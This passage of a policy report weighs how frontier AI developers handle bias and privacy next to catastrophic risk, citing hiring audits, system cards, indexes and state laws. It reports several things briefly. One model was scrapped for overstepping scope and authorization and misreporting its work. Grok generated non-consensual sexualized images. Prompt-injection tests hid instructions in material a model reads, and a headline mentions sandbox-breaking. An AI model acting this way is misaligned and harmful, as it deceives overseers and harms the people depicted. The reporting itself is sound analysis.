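Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure this effect, which they named outcome homogenization. They divide the share of people who fail with every decision-maker by the share that would fail if the decisions were independent:

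*H* = observed rate of failure everywhere ÷ product of the decision-makers' separate failure rates

Suppose two models each misjudge two people out of four. If they misjudge the same two, the observed rate is 0.5 and the expected rate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so *H* is 2. If they misjudge different people, nobody is misjudged twice and *H* is 0. An *H* of 1 means the observed rate is what chance would predict.

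The researchers tested whether shared training data raises this number. Using US census records covering 3.6 million people, they trained models to predict whether people had jobs, how their incomes compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. In one version, the models learned from the same people's records, and in the other, from separate samples of the same population. They ran similar tests on 1,000 German credit records and on data about law students. Shared data generally made the models fail the same individuals more often, although average error rates were nearly identical. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so a test that compares only groups could miss it.

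The results for shared models were mixed. On a task of spotting earrings and necklaces in celebrity photographs, models built on a common foundation model were less homogeneous than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. With text, the result depended on how they adapted the shared model. The study therefore doesn't establish that a frontier model will make all its customers reject the same people. Better models may not solve the problem of homogeneous outcomes. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found such outcomes in systems already in use, and improvements to individual models mostly did not reduce them.

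*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real hiring. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that scored job applicants on how they played online games. The records cover about 3.4 million applicants and 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. The paper also reanalyzes an experiment from 2019 to 2021 in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the rate of rejection by every employer matched the rate expected by chance.

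There were also racial disparities that were not apparent from the overall figures. US regulators look for possible discrimination when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the algorithms recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, which passes this test. When the researchers examined each position separately, about 11 percent of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and these positions received about 26 percent of all applications from Black applicants.

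Few people faced complete exclusion, however. The researchers simulated how 939 applicants would have fared with 495 of the company's models, and every applicant got a positive recommendation from at least 52. But nobody applies for every job, and an applicant who applied more widely, for the kinds of jobs that similar people sought, would need about 25 applications to bring her chance of being rejected by all of them below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. Even then, a positive recommendation would only have got her application to a human recruiter. The study shows that monoculture can harm applicants but not that frontier models cause it, because the models it examined were small and came from a specialist vendor.

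### Audits of language models in hiring and lending

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a job market in which each firm picked a language model at random to rank résumés and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, around 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms' preferences had been independent. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for every job, so not all of the rejections were necessarily unfair.

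In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tried to separate agreement about qualifications from agreement about age, race and sex. They invented 760 pairs of candidates across 76 occupations, then changed one candidate's name and graduation date to create eight versions of that candidate's profile. Ten openly available models chose between the candidates 20 times for each version. The researchers tested each model both as a base model, with only its initial training, and after further training to follow instructions.

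A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose her less than half the time. Base models excluded 5.6 percent of candidates, and the further-trained models excluded 17.3 percent. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more about who was qualified, which employers would welcome. But the further-trained models also excluded an average of 20.1 percent of older candidates, compared with 14.5 percent of younger ones. For the eight combinations of age, race and sex, the rates ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent.

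The bias sometimes runs opposite to the expected direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models, each on more than 24,000 pairs of applications. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favored white applicants by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model either showed no significant racial gap or favored Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. A developer could therefore introduce one bias while correcting another, and a test result for an old model is weak evidence about its successor.

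In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models gave women lower scores when the job advertisement stressed traits such as assertiveness, and "communal" wording partly reversed the penalty. The experiment may overstate the effect in ordinary hiring because the models reacted mainly to an explicit label stating the candidate's sex or race, which most real résumés do not contain.

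In lending, the loss to each person can be small. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) asked language models to set mortgage rates for invented applicants who differed only in their stated race. In one experiment, three models produced a gap at least as large as the 13.1 basis points (0.131 percentage points) that earlier research had found in real lending. A gap of 13.1 basis points on a $300,000 loan would cost a borrower roughly $390 in the first year. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited a real lender's pricing rather than a language model. It found that, at the same level of risk, women got worse rates than men, while Black borrowers got better rates than other groups.

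These audits are good evidence that a developer can test for bias before release, and that testing each model alone is not enough. They are much weaker evidence that the harm from such bias is catastrophic. The hiring audits use invented candidates, and Bone and colleagues tested mid-sized models, not the most capable ones. None of the studies measures how long rejected people stay out of work.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

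The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how seriously each person can be harmed. Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. Officials initially estimated about 26,000, and the government later recognized many more. Some had to repay everything they had received because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and many owed tens of thousands of euros. Families lost their homes or broke up under the debt.

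From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model, trained on past cases, to choose which claims officials should check by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model gave applicants without Dutch citizenship a higher risk score, and that the officials who reviewed a claim received no explanation of why the model had selected it. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

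The government offered each recognized parent at least €30,000, which comes to at least €780 million for 26,000 parents. The full cost of redress has run to several billion euros. That exceeds the $1 billion threshold in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but the harm came from thousands of separate decisions over more than a decade, not from a single identifiable incident.

The model was not the main cause of the harm. Harsh repayment rules and officials who presumed guilt caused much of it, and some of the accusations came before the model. The model was also a simple system that the authority ran itself, so a frontier developer's framework would not have prevented the scandal. The case still shows that unfair selection can cause serious harm that is hard to recover from, since repaying a family years later does not undo the years it spent in debt.

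### The sexualized images that Grok produced

The Dutch case took years, but harm to privacy and dignity can also happen quickly. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Many of the targets were women who had shared pictures of themselves.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images (roughly 190 a minute) in the 11 days from December 29 to January 8, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million. The New York Times counted more cautiously and found at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women over nine days. The totals differ partly because the two counts defined a sexualized image differently. The campaign group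 also could not tell from its method how many of the people shown had consented.

Before this, such harm was hard to quantify. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stated that non-consensual AI-generated intimate images were well documented, but that systematic data on how common they were remained limited. The report also excluded bias and privacy from its scope, which the 2025 edition had included.

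Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general opened one on January 14. The European Commission opened proceedings later that month. X first limited the feature to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

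xAI's own Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, had no release condition for such images. It dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The framework limited how often a model could answer dangerous questions about biological weapons, but not how often it could undress a real person. xAI's usage rules did forbid pornographic depictions of real people, so the company had recognized the harm without making any release depend on preventing it.

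xAI had also merged with X, so developer and deployer were effectively the same business, and a tester there could have found the problem by uploading a few photographs. As with OpenAI's criteria, the remaining reason for leaving such images out is severity, and the answer again depends on whether psychological injury counts.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Whether dispersed harm deserves as much attention as a possible disaster depends on a few assumptions, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose a biased model costs 40 million people $50 each per year, a total of $2 billion. Suppose another model creates a small yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, and that a government values preventing each death at $10 million. The attack would then count as a loss of $100 billion, and its expected yearly loss would be $100 billion multiplied by its yearly probability.

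| Yearly chance of the attack (invented) | Expected yearly loss from the attack | Compared with $2 billion in small losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | $100 million | The small losses are 20 times larger |
| 2 percent | $2 billion | Equal |
| 5 percent | $5 billion | The attack is 2.5 times larger |

The ranking therefore depends on how likely the disaster is, which nobody knows well for frontier AI, and on how bad it could be. If the attack could kill 10 million people instead, a yearly chance of one in 50,000 would be enough to match the small losses. Even a careful developer could hardly rule out a chance that small, which is the best argument for concentrating on catastrophe.

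The table also assumes that small losses add up the way large ones do. Many people would reject this, because no number of $50 losses seems as bad as a death. If small losses do not count against deaths at all, the attack ranks first at any probability. One compromise is to count only losses that seriously affect someone's life. Suppose 200,000 of the 40 million people lose $5,000 each because the model costs them a job, and the rest lose about $25 each. The total is still about $2 billion, but only $1 billion of it is serious losses, and an attack with a 1 percent yearly chance would match that. So it matters whether a shared model keeps rejecting the same applicants.

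Finally, a refund can repair some harms. If the company could find the victims and repay 90 percent of their losses, $200 million in losses would remain, which would equal the expected yearly loss from an attack with a 0.2 percent chance of happening each year. Nobody can undo a death, so reversibility is usually a reason to give catastrophes priority. But many privacy harms are permanent too, so it doesn't justify leaving out privacy.

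### What a single-incident rule excludes

Some thresholds rule out this comparison. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refers to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. In the invented example, the biased model costs people $2 billion every year, but no one decision costs more than a few thousand dollars. A strict reading of "single incident" would exclude the whole loss, however long it continued.

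Deaths can fall outside the rule in the same way. Suppose 60 hospitals use the same model, and over a year its faulty advice on drug doses kills one patient in each. The 60 deaths pass the threshold if the fault in the model counts as one incident, but fall far short if each death counts as a separate incident. In that case, OpenAI could still choose to treat the fault as a serious risk, but would not have to under the numerical threshold.

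The rule is reasonable because investigators can usually identify the cause of a sudden event, whereas an applicant's long unemployment may have many causes. Without some limit, a company with hundreds of millions of users could also reach $1 billion in losses through almost any defect, including a billing error of a few dollars. A developer could avoid both problems by adding up all the losses from one fault over a year, but counting only people who lost more than a set amount, for example $1,000. The billing error would then not count, but the losses of the 200,000 people who lost jobs because of the biased model in the example would still reach $1 billion.

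How to respond to a serious harm depends on how fast it spreads and how hard it is to reverse. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from an international organization based in China, defines catastrophic risks as widespread and difficult to reverse, whether or not they come from a single incident. It recommends setting capability thresholds before deployment for these risks, continued monitoring and early adjustment for harms that build up slowly, and rapid containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast. Biased hiring fits the advice on monitoring. The Grok images needed rapid containment, but because the victims could not get them back, Grok also needed a test before release.

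## Whether developers manage fairness and privacy by other means

Anthropic and OpenAI say that other policies deal with the harms their frontier frameworks leave out. Google and Microsoft run responsible AI programs that predate their frontier frameworks. All four companies have published rules or reports on fairness and privacy, but these publications do not establish whether the fairness and privacy work can change a model before people use it, as a test for cyberattack skills can.

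Six questions help compare the two kinds of work. Is a named person or office responsible? Does the company measure the problem? Has it said what result would be unacceptable? Does a bad result affect the release? Does the company publish the results? Does anyone outside the company check them?

OpenAI's handling of Astra's cyberattack skills earns at least a partial yes to all six, which makes it a useful standard of comparison.

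### Usage policies and rules for model behavior

Usage policies restrict what customers may do with a model. OpenAI's policy, revised in October 2025, prohibits inferring sensitive attributes about people, building facial recognition databases without consent, and automating high-stakes decisions about jobs, housing or credit without human review. Google's policy on generative AI also requires human supervision of such decisions. Using ChatGPT to guess which of several million people are gay would therefore break OpenAI's rules, even though no threshold in its frontier framework covers this.

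These policies govern what customers do, so they can do little about a fault in the model. If a model marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, an employer can obey every rule and still unfairly reject mothers, and the developer would have no forbidden request to detect. Closing the customer's account, the usual penalty for a violation, also leaves the model unchanged.

Developers also write rules for the models themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec includes sections on fairness and protecting privacy, and the company trains its models to apply the document to a large set of realistic situations. Anthropic's equivalent, its constitution, lists fairness and privacy among the values Claude should weigh. Because these rules shape training, they can address biases that no customer asked for.

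Anthropic has also linked the constitution to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Once a model reaches the policy's threshold for automated research, Anthropic plans to search its development logs for training processes or data that are out of line with the constitution. The search could in principle find data that had made Claude less fair, although its main purpose is to catch security threats and worrying conduct. But neither the Model Spec nor the constitution states how unfair a model may be before its developer must hold it back.

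### Certification and privacy programs

Certification adds an outside check. ISO 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages AI. Anthropic obtained certification in January 2025, and Google and Microsoft have certificates for some of their products. ISO 27701, the privacy standard that OpenAI cites in its Frontier Governance Framework, sets similar requirements for managing personal information.

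The auditors examine a company's procedures more than its models. Under ISO 42001, a company must assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. Suppose a developer finds that its model scores older applicants five points lower than equally qualified younger ones, records the result and decides that the difference is acceptable. The developer could keep its certificate, because the standard sets no limit on such differences.

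In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) make a respectable argument for checking procedures. Researchers broadly agree that fairness depends on context, which is a problem for a model that serves many contexts. Raman, Shen and colleagues conclude that nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for such a model, but that people can specify the processes its provider and deployers should follow. On this view, ISO 42001 is right not to set a figure.

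However, the processes in their title are disclosure and evaluation, and a certificate gives a customer little of either. An employer choosing between two certified models learns that each developer has a procedure, but not which model treats older applicants worse.

Privacy programs are limited in a different way because they mostly protect the company's own users. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking people with consumer accounts whether it could train models on their conversations, and it extended storage to five years for those who agreed. Users had no way to pass this choice on to the people they had discussed, such as a colleague with depression. That colleague's protection depends on the developer's own checks for memorized data.

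### Responsible-AI reports and research

Google organized its February 2025 Responsible AI Progress Report around the four functions of the NIST AI RMF, and Microsoft has used the same functions to organize its Responsible AI Transparency Reports. This makes the reports easy to compare with NIST's guidance, but an organization can report on all four functions without saying what result would stop a release.

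Microsoft comes closest to a fairness threshold. The June 2022 version of its Responsible AI Standard requires teams to check whether a system works about equally well for different demographic groups. Each team chooses its own targets for the lowest acceptable performance for any group and the largest acceptable difference between groups, but outsiders seldom see these targets. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI oversees the standard and reviews sensitive uses, including those that could affect a person's legal status or opportunities in life.

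Developers also publish research on bias. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 2 to make 70 kinds of decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or a visa, while they varied the age, sex and race of the person concerned. The model favored women and people who were not white, and was less favorable to people over 60. Careful instructions reduced these effects.

In 2024, OpenAI researchers tested whether ChatGPT answered differently depending on the user's name. They reported that fewer than 1 percent of the differences they found reflected a harmful stereotype.

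Both studies used methods that a developer could repeat before every release. A study of Claude 2 is weak evidence about a model from 2026, because the hiring audits found that bias can reverse from one model generation to the next.

The table applies the six questions to these instruments, with OpenAI's cyber threshold for comparison. "Not public" means the company has not published a rule but may have an internal one.

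| Instrument | Owner | Measure | Threshold | Consequence for release | Published results | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policies | Company enforcement staff | Tests of refusals | Not public | Mainly penalties for users | Some | Not required |
| Rules for model behavior | The developer | For some rules | Not public | Not specified | Some | Not required |
| ISO certification | The standard requires one | The company chooses | Conformity with the standard | None automatic | The certificate | Yes |
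| Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard | Office of Responsible AI | Performance by group | Teams set targets | Internal review | Mostly summaries | Not required |
| Google's progress report | The company | Describes several | Not public | Internal review before launch | Summaries | Some |
| OpenAI's cyber threshold | Safety Advisory Group | Capability tests | "High" and "Critical" | Required safeguards | System card | Some |

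Fairness and privacy work therefore has owners and measures, but it mostly lacks a public threshold and a stated consequence for release. The system cards allow a closer look because they report both kinds of test on the same model at the same time.

### Bias and biological risk in one Claude system card

Anthropic groups three tests under "bias and integrity": political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ. Outside researchers designed BBQ to detect stereotypes. A question might describe a young man and an old man in a phone shop and ask which of them has trouble with technology. If the text doesn't say, the correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the old man has relied on a stereotype. In other versions the text gives the answer, so testers can see whether a stereotype leads the model to a wrong answer.

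Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which the company released on September 22, opens with a summary of all its tests. The table compares some of those findings.

| Subject | Finding for Opus 5.5 | Response described in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Can help with known weapons; not judged able to help with novel ones as the threshold requires | Same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 |
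| Cyberattacks | Equals or exceeds Claude Mythos 5.1 on every reported test | Wider safety margin against attempts to bypass the safeguards |
| Usage Policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity together | Broadly comparable to Opus 5 | None |
| Political even-handedness | Slightly better than Opus 5 | None |
| Election integrity | Slightly lower than Opus 5, within the margin of error | None |
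| Tracking and surveillance, in longer conversations | Worse than Opus 5 | None |

Some of the blanks in the last column are reasonable, since neither an improvement nor a small drop within the margin of error calls for a new safeguard. The result on tracking and surveillance is harder to dismiss, because it concerns privacy and the model got worse. A stalker who spread his requests over a long conversation might get more help from Opus 5.5 than from its predecessor. Anthropic may have judged the change too small to matter, but without a threshold, readers cannot tell how large a decline would have mattered.

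The baselines also differ. Anthropic judged the biological results against a written description of a dangerous ability. It relied partly on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1 as well, because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the novel-weapons threshold. For bias, the summary gives only a comparison with Opus 5, so "broadly comparable" is reassuring only if Opus 5 was fair enough.

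Anthropic has more options for responding to dangerous abilities than releasing or delaying a model. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organizations that want to use Mythos for work in those fields have to apply.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) explained that when Fable blocks a request about cybersecurity, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 5 answers blocked requests about biology. Anthropic has kept adjusting the safeguards to reduce inconvenience for legitimate users. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60 percent fewer for cybersecurity and about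 40 percent fewer for biology. The company says that protection is as robust as before.

A developer could treat hiring the same way. If a new model did badly on matched résumés, the developer could route applicant-ranking requests to an older model that did better, or allow that use only for customers who agreed to test their results. It could still release the new model for other uses. The developer would need a reliable way to recognize such requests, and the older model might have biases of its own, but the technique already exists for other subjects.

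### What the political even-handedness scores measure

Anthropic's most detailed published method for assessing fairness covers political bias. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of six models. The test uses pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposing political positions, such as requests for essays for and against a tax. Another model grades whether the two answers have similar depth, engagement and quality.

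Most of the even-handedness scores were close. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, xAI's Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. Anthropic did not test every model under the same conditions. AI News reported that the company ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) and warned against treating the results as a controlled comparison.

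Models ranked differently on a second measure, how often they acknowledged opposing viewpoints. eWeek's *Anthropic* reported that Opus 4.1 did so in 46 percent of cases, Grok 4 in 34, Llama 4 in 31 and Sonnet 4.5 in 28. Llama 4 was slightly ahead of Sonnet 4.5 on this measure, despite being far behind it on the first. A developer that wanted a threshold for political fairness would have to decide which measure to use, so the earlier objection about contested measures of fairness also applies here.

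The choice of grader also affected the scores. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 graded 250 of the prompts in place of Claude. Their grades differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The check is useful for revealing such differences, but it did not establish which grader was right.

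Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had rewritten Claude's system prompt to tell the model to avoid unsolicited political opinions and use neutral terms. The company had also trained Claude not to sway users on high-stakes political questions. So a developer can define a kind of fairness, measure it, publish scores for itself and its competitors, and change its product. Anthropic did this while the Trump administration was demanding ideologically neutral models for government use, which gave companies a commercial reason to work on political bias in particular.

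Treating political positions even-handedly is a small part of what NIST means by fairness. A model could write equally good essays for and against a tax and still score a woman's job application below that of an equally qualified man.

### Privacy and cyber results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gives bias less visible attention in its latest cards. The GPT-5 card, from August 2025, had a section on BBQ, a bias benchmark. In the GPT-6 Astra card, thirteen months later, the sections before the preparedness assessment cover safe answers, resistance to attack, health, hallucinations, alignment and monitoring of the model's reasoning, and none of their headings mentions bias or fairness. OpenAI does test how the model responds to hateful requests that combine text and images, but this doesn't measure whether the model treats people equally, for example when it compares two job applicants.

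Developers address privacy under other names. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company filtered the training data to reduce personal information, but does not state how much remained. It also reports several tests of whether the model discloses data or helps to steal it. In one, the model worked in realistic office software, with confusing instructions and permissions that made mistakes likely. Testers ran the tasks with and without a policy telling the model when to ask the user for approval.

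| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Data disclosed improperly, without the approval policy | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Data disclosed improperly, with the approval policy | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized transactions, without the approval policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorized transactions, with the approval policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board, such as to disclose private information | 52% | 0% |

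Astra did much better than the earlier model. But it disclosed data improperly slightly more often with the approval policy than without it, perhaps by chance. With the policy, improper disclosure was the most common failure OpenAI measured in these tasks. The rates would be much lower in ordinary work, because the testers designed the situations to cause trouble.

Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI security, also tried to make the model steal or destroy data, among other things, by hiding instructions in material it read. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate of these attacks was 8.5 percent against Astra and 27 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol.

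These results answer more of the six questions than one might expect from a framework that treats privacy mainly as security. OpenAI measured a privacy problem, published the rates and trained the model to reduce it. It did not say what rate of improper disclosure would have prevented the launch. The tests also cover only data that leaks during a task, so they provide no evidence about what Astra can infer about a person from innocent messages.

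OpenAI responded much more extensively to the cyber results. Besides pausing some work and monitoring internal use, it encrypted saved versions of Astra and required alignment tests that could block the model from internal use. It also extended monitoring to outside customers' use of the model with tools, which took significant computing power.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, follows the same pattern, with the preparedness assessment near the beginning, ahead of the section on safeguards. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the larger launch was OpenAI's first public release of a model at its High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also found that the new models resisted attempts to bypass their rules less well than before, and in response it changed how readily they refuse high-risk requests before launch. This makes it more noticeable that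 no response is described for the surveillance result for Opus 5.5.

### Releases that companies changed over bias or privacy

Companies have delayed, withdrawn or limited products over bias and privacy concerns. These cases are the best evidence that other policies can have real consequences.

In June 2022, under its Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft announced that it would retire facial analysis features that were supposed to infer people's emotions, sex and age, and would limit who could use facial recognition. It made these changes to address privacy and the risk of discrimination. This is close to a release condition for fairness, although it applied to a specialized service, not a general-purpose model.

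OpenAI addressed a privacy risk in GPT-4, a general-purpose model, without needing to call the risk catastrophic. When it added image input in 2023, it worried that people would use the model to identify strangers from photographs. Before the public launch, it trained the model to refuse such requests. OpenAI reported in the system card that the model refused more than 98 percent of them in its tests.

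In other cases the company acted only after outsiders complained. Google suspended Gemini's images of people in February 2024, weeks after launching the feature, because it had produced historically inaccurate pictures, such as racially diverse German soldiers of the 1940s. Google had apparently introduced this bias while trying to correct a different one. It restored the feature for some users that August with a newer image model.

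In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves screenshots. Security researchers pointed out that an intruder could read the stored record, and in June Microsoft postponed the release. It made the feature optional and added encryption, then released it widely in April 2025. Google also delayed its Bard chatbot in the European Union in 2023 after the Irish data protection regulator asked for more information about privacy.

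None of these companies had said in advance what result would lead to the change. They relied on judgment, often under public pressure, and might not have responded to a less visible fault. For example, a model that marks down mothers in thousands of separate hiring decisions doesn't produce an embarrassing image that users can share.

OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Overstepping instructions is a loss-of-control concern, but an inaccurate report to a user is also an ordinary reliability failure. The decision suggests that OpenAI can hold back a flagship model over a flaw that falls short of a catastrophe threshold, and it could do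 the same over bias if it chose to.

### Two independent indexes

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts assessed eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including current harms and safety frameworks. The grade for current harms draws on safety benchmarks and on practices such as protecting users' data. Bias is only a small part of this grade, assessed through collections of tests that include BBQ.

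Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall, and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, got grades in the D range. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had the best grades for both current harms and safety frameworks. If the two sets of grades were unrelated, the chance that the same three of the eight companies would lead both would be 1 in 56, so the match is unlikely to be luck.

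The match may reflect these companies' large safety staffs and their habit of publishing more than most competitors, which help them in every area. The same experts also graded both areas, so a good impression of a company in one may have influenced its grade in the other. Microsoft was not among the eight companies.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures what companies disclose. Its 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including ones on training data, a model's risks and its effects after release. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. The average was about 40. IBM, which the safety index did not grade, scored 95, so a company that sells AI models to businesses can disclose much more.

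Anthropic, Google and OpenAI again score higher than the other companies that appear in both indexes, but OpenAI leads the next company, China's DeepSeek, by only three points. A high score also does not mean that a model is fair, because a company could earn credit for publishing its bias results, or lose it for withholding them, regardless of how good the results are.

Together, the indexes do not support the idea that companies with better catastrophe policies neglect current harms more than their competitors do. They also cannot show whether work on one subject takes resources from the other inside a company, because a large developer could do more than its competitors on both and still do too little on one. The samples are also very small. With eight companies, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant by conventional standards. With four, the number of developers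 compared here, it has to exceed 0.95. Better evidence would come from following each company over time, for example by recording which bias and privacy tests it keeps, adds or drops in successive system cards.

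## Whether law and public bodies cover what the frameworks leave out

A developer has a good reason to leave biased hiring out of its frontier framework if a court or regulator already deals with it. Since the companies' policies on fairness and privacy mostly lack a public threshold, the case for limiting the frameworks to catastrophic risk depends heavily on what the law requires and whether anyone enforces it.

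### Three American laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risk from the most powerful AI models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the first, SB 53, in September 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill the year before (Goodwin, 2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft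 if a human did it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same casualty and damage figures.

The second part alone excludes many harms. Bad medical advice is not on the list of conduct, so it would not count even if it killed 60 patients in a single incident. A biased hiring model meets neither part, however many applicants it harms.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
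|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025; amendments March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Harm covered | Catastrophic risk | Same definition as California | Closely follows California and New York |
| Main duties | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Same framework and transparency reports as California; incident reports | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit |
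| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if death is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Standards | Developer describes how it approaches national and international standards | Same framework duty as California | Developer explains its compliance with industry safety standards |

New York's law originally set a different threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that since the amendments of March 2026, the two states' laws have used the same definition and required identical frameworks. The change extended New York's law to smaller disasters but not to new kinds of harm. Illinois then adopted what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts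 Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the same "core regulatory template".

SB 53's reference to standards does not ensure that frameworks cover the AI RMF's seven characteristics. The think tank Brookings describes the law as requiring frameworks to show alignment with national and international standards. According to the bill's official summary, reproduced by CalMatters, a large developer must only describe how it "approaches" incorporating them. SB 53 does not name the AI RMF, and a developer could cite NIST on security without mentioning fairness.

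The laws may even discourage a developer from broadening its framework. Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and California can fine it up to $1 million for a violation. If the company added a promise to test every model for hiring bias, it could be fined for missing a test that no law had required. Its lawyers might therefore advise it to make the promise outside the framework, such as in a blog post.

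Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Another firm, Akerman, compares the law to securities regulation, because it makes companies disclose their plans and has auditors check whether they follow them, without the state judging which models are good or bad. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a developer that had never tested for bias, if its plan did not call for such tests. This supports the critics' fear that audits will miss what the frameworks leave out.

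None of this helps a harmed person much. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that under the RAISE Act, members of the public can report a critical safety incident but cannot sue. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law.

However, lawmakers have also addressed discrimination. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and proposals, which focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception. State legislatures, much like the developers, cover different subjects separately, in their case through separate statutes. If the other statutes work, this is reasonable support for specialization.

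### The wider definition in the EU

The European Union's AI Act covers more in a single law. It defines systemic risk as risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the model.

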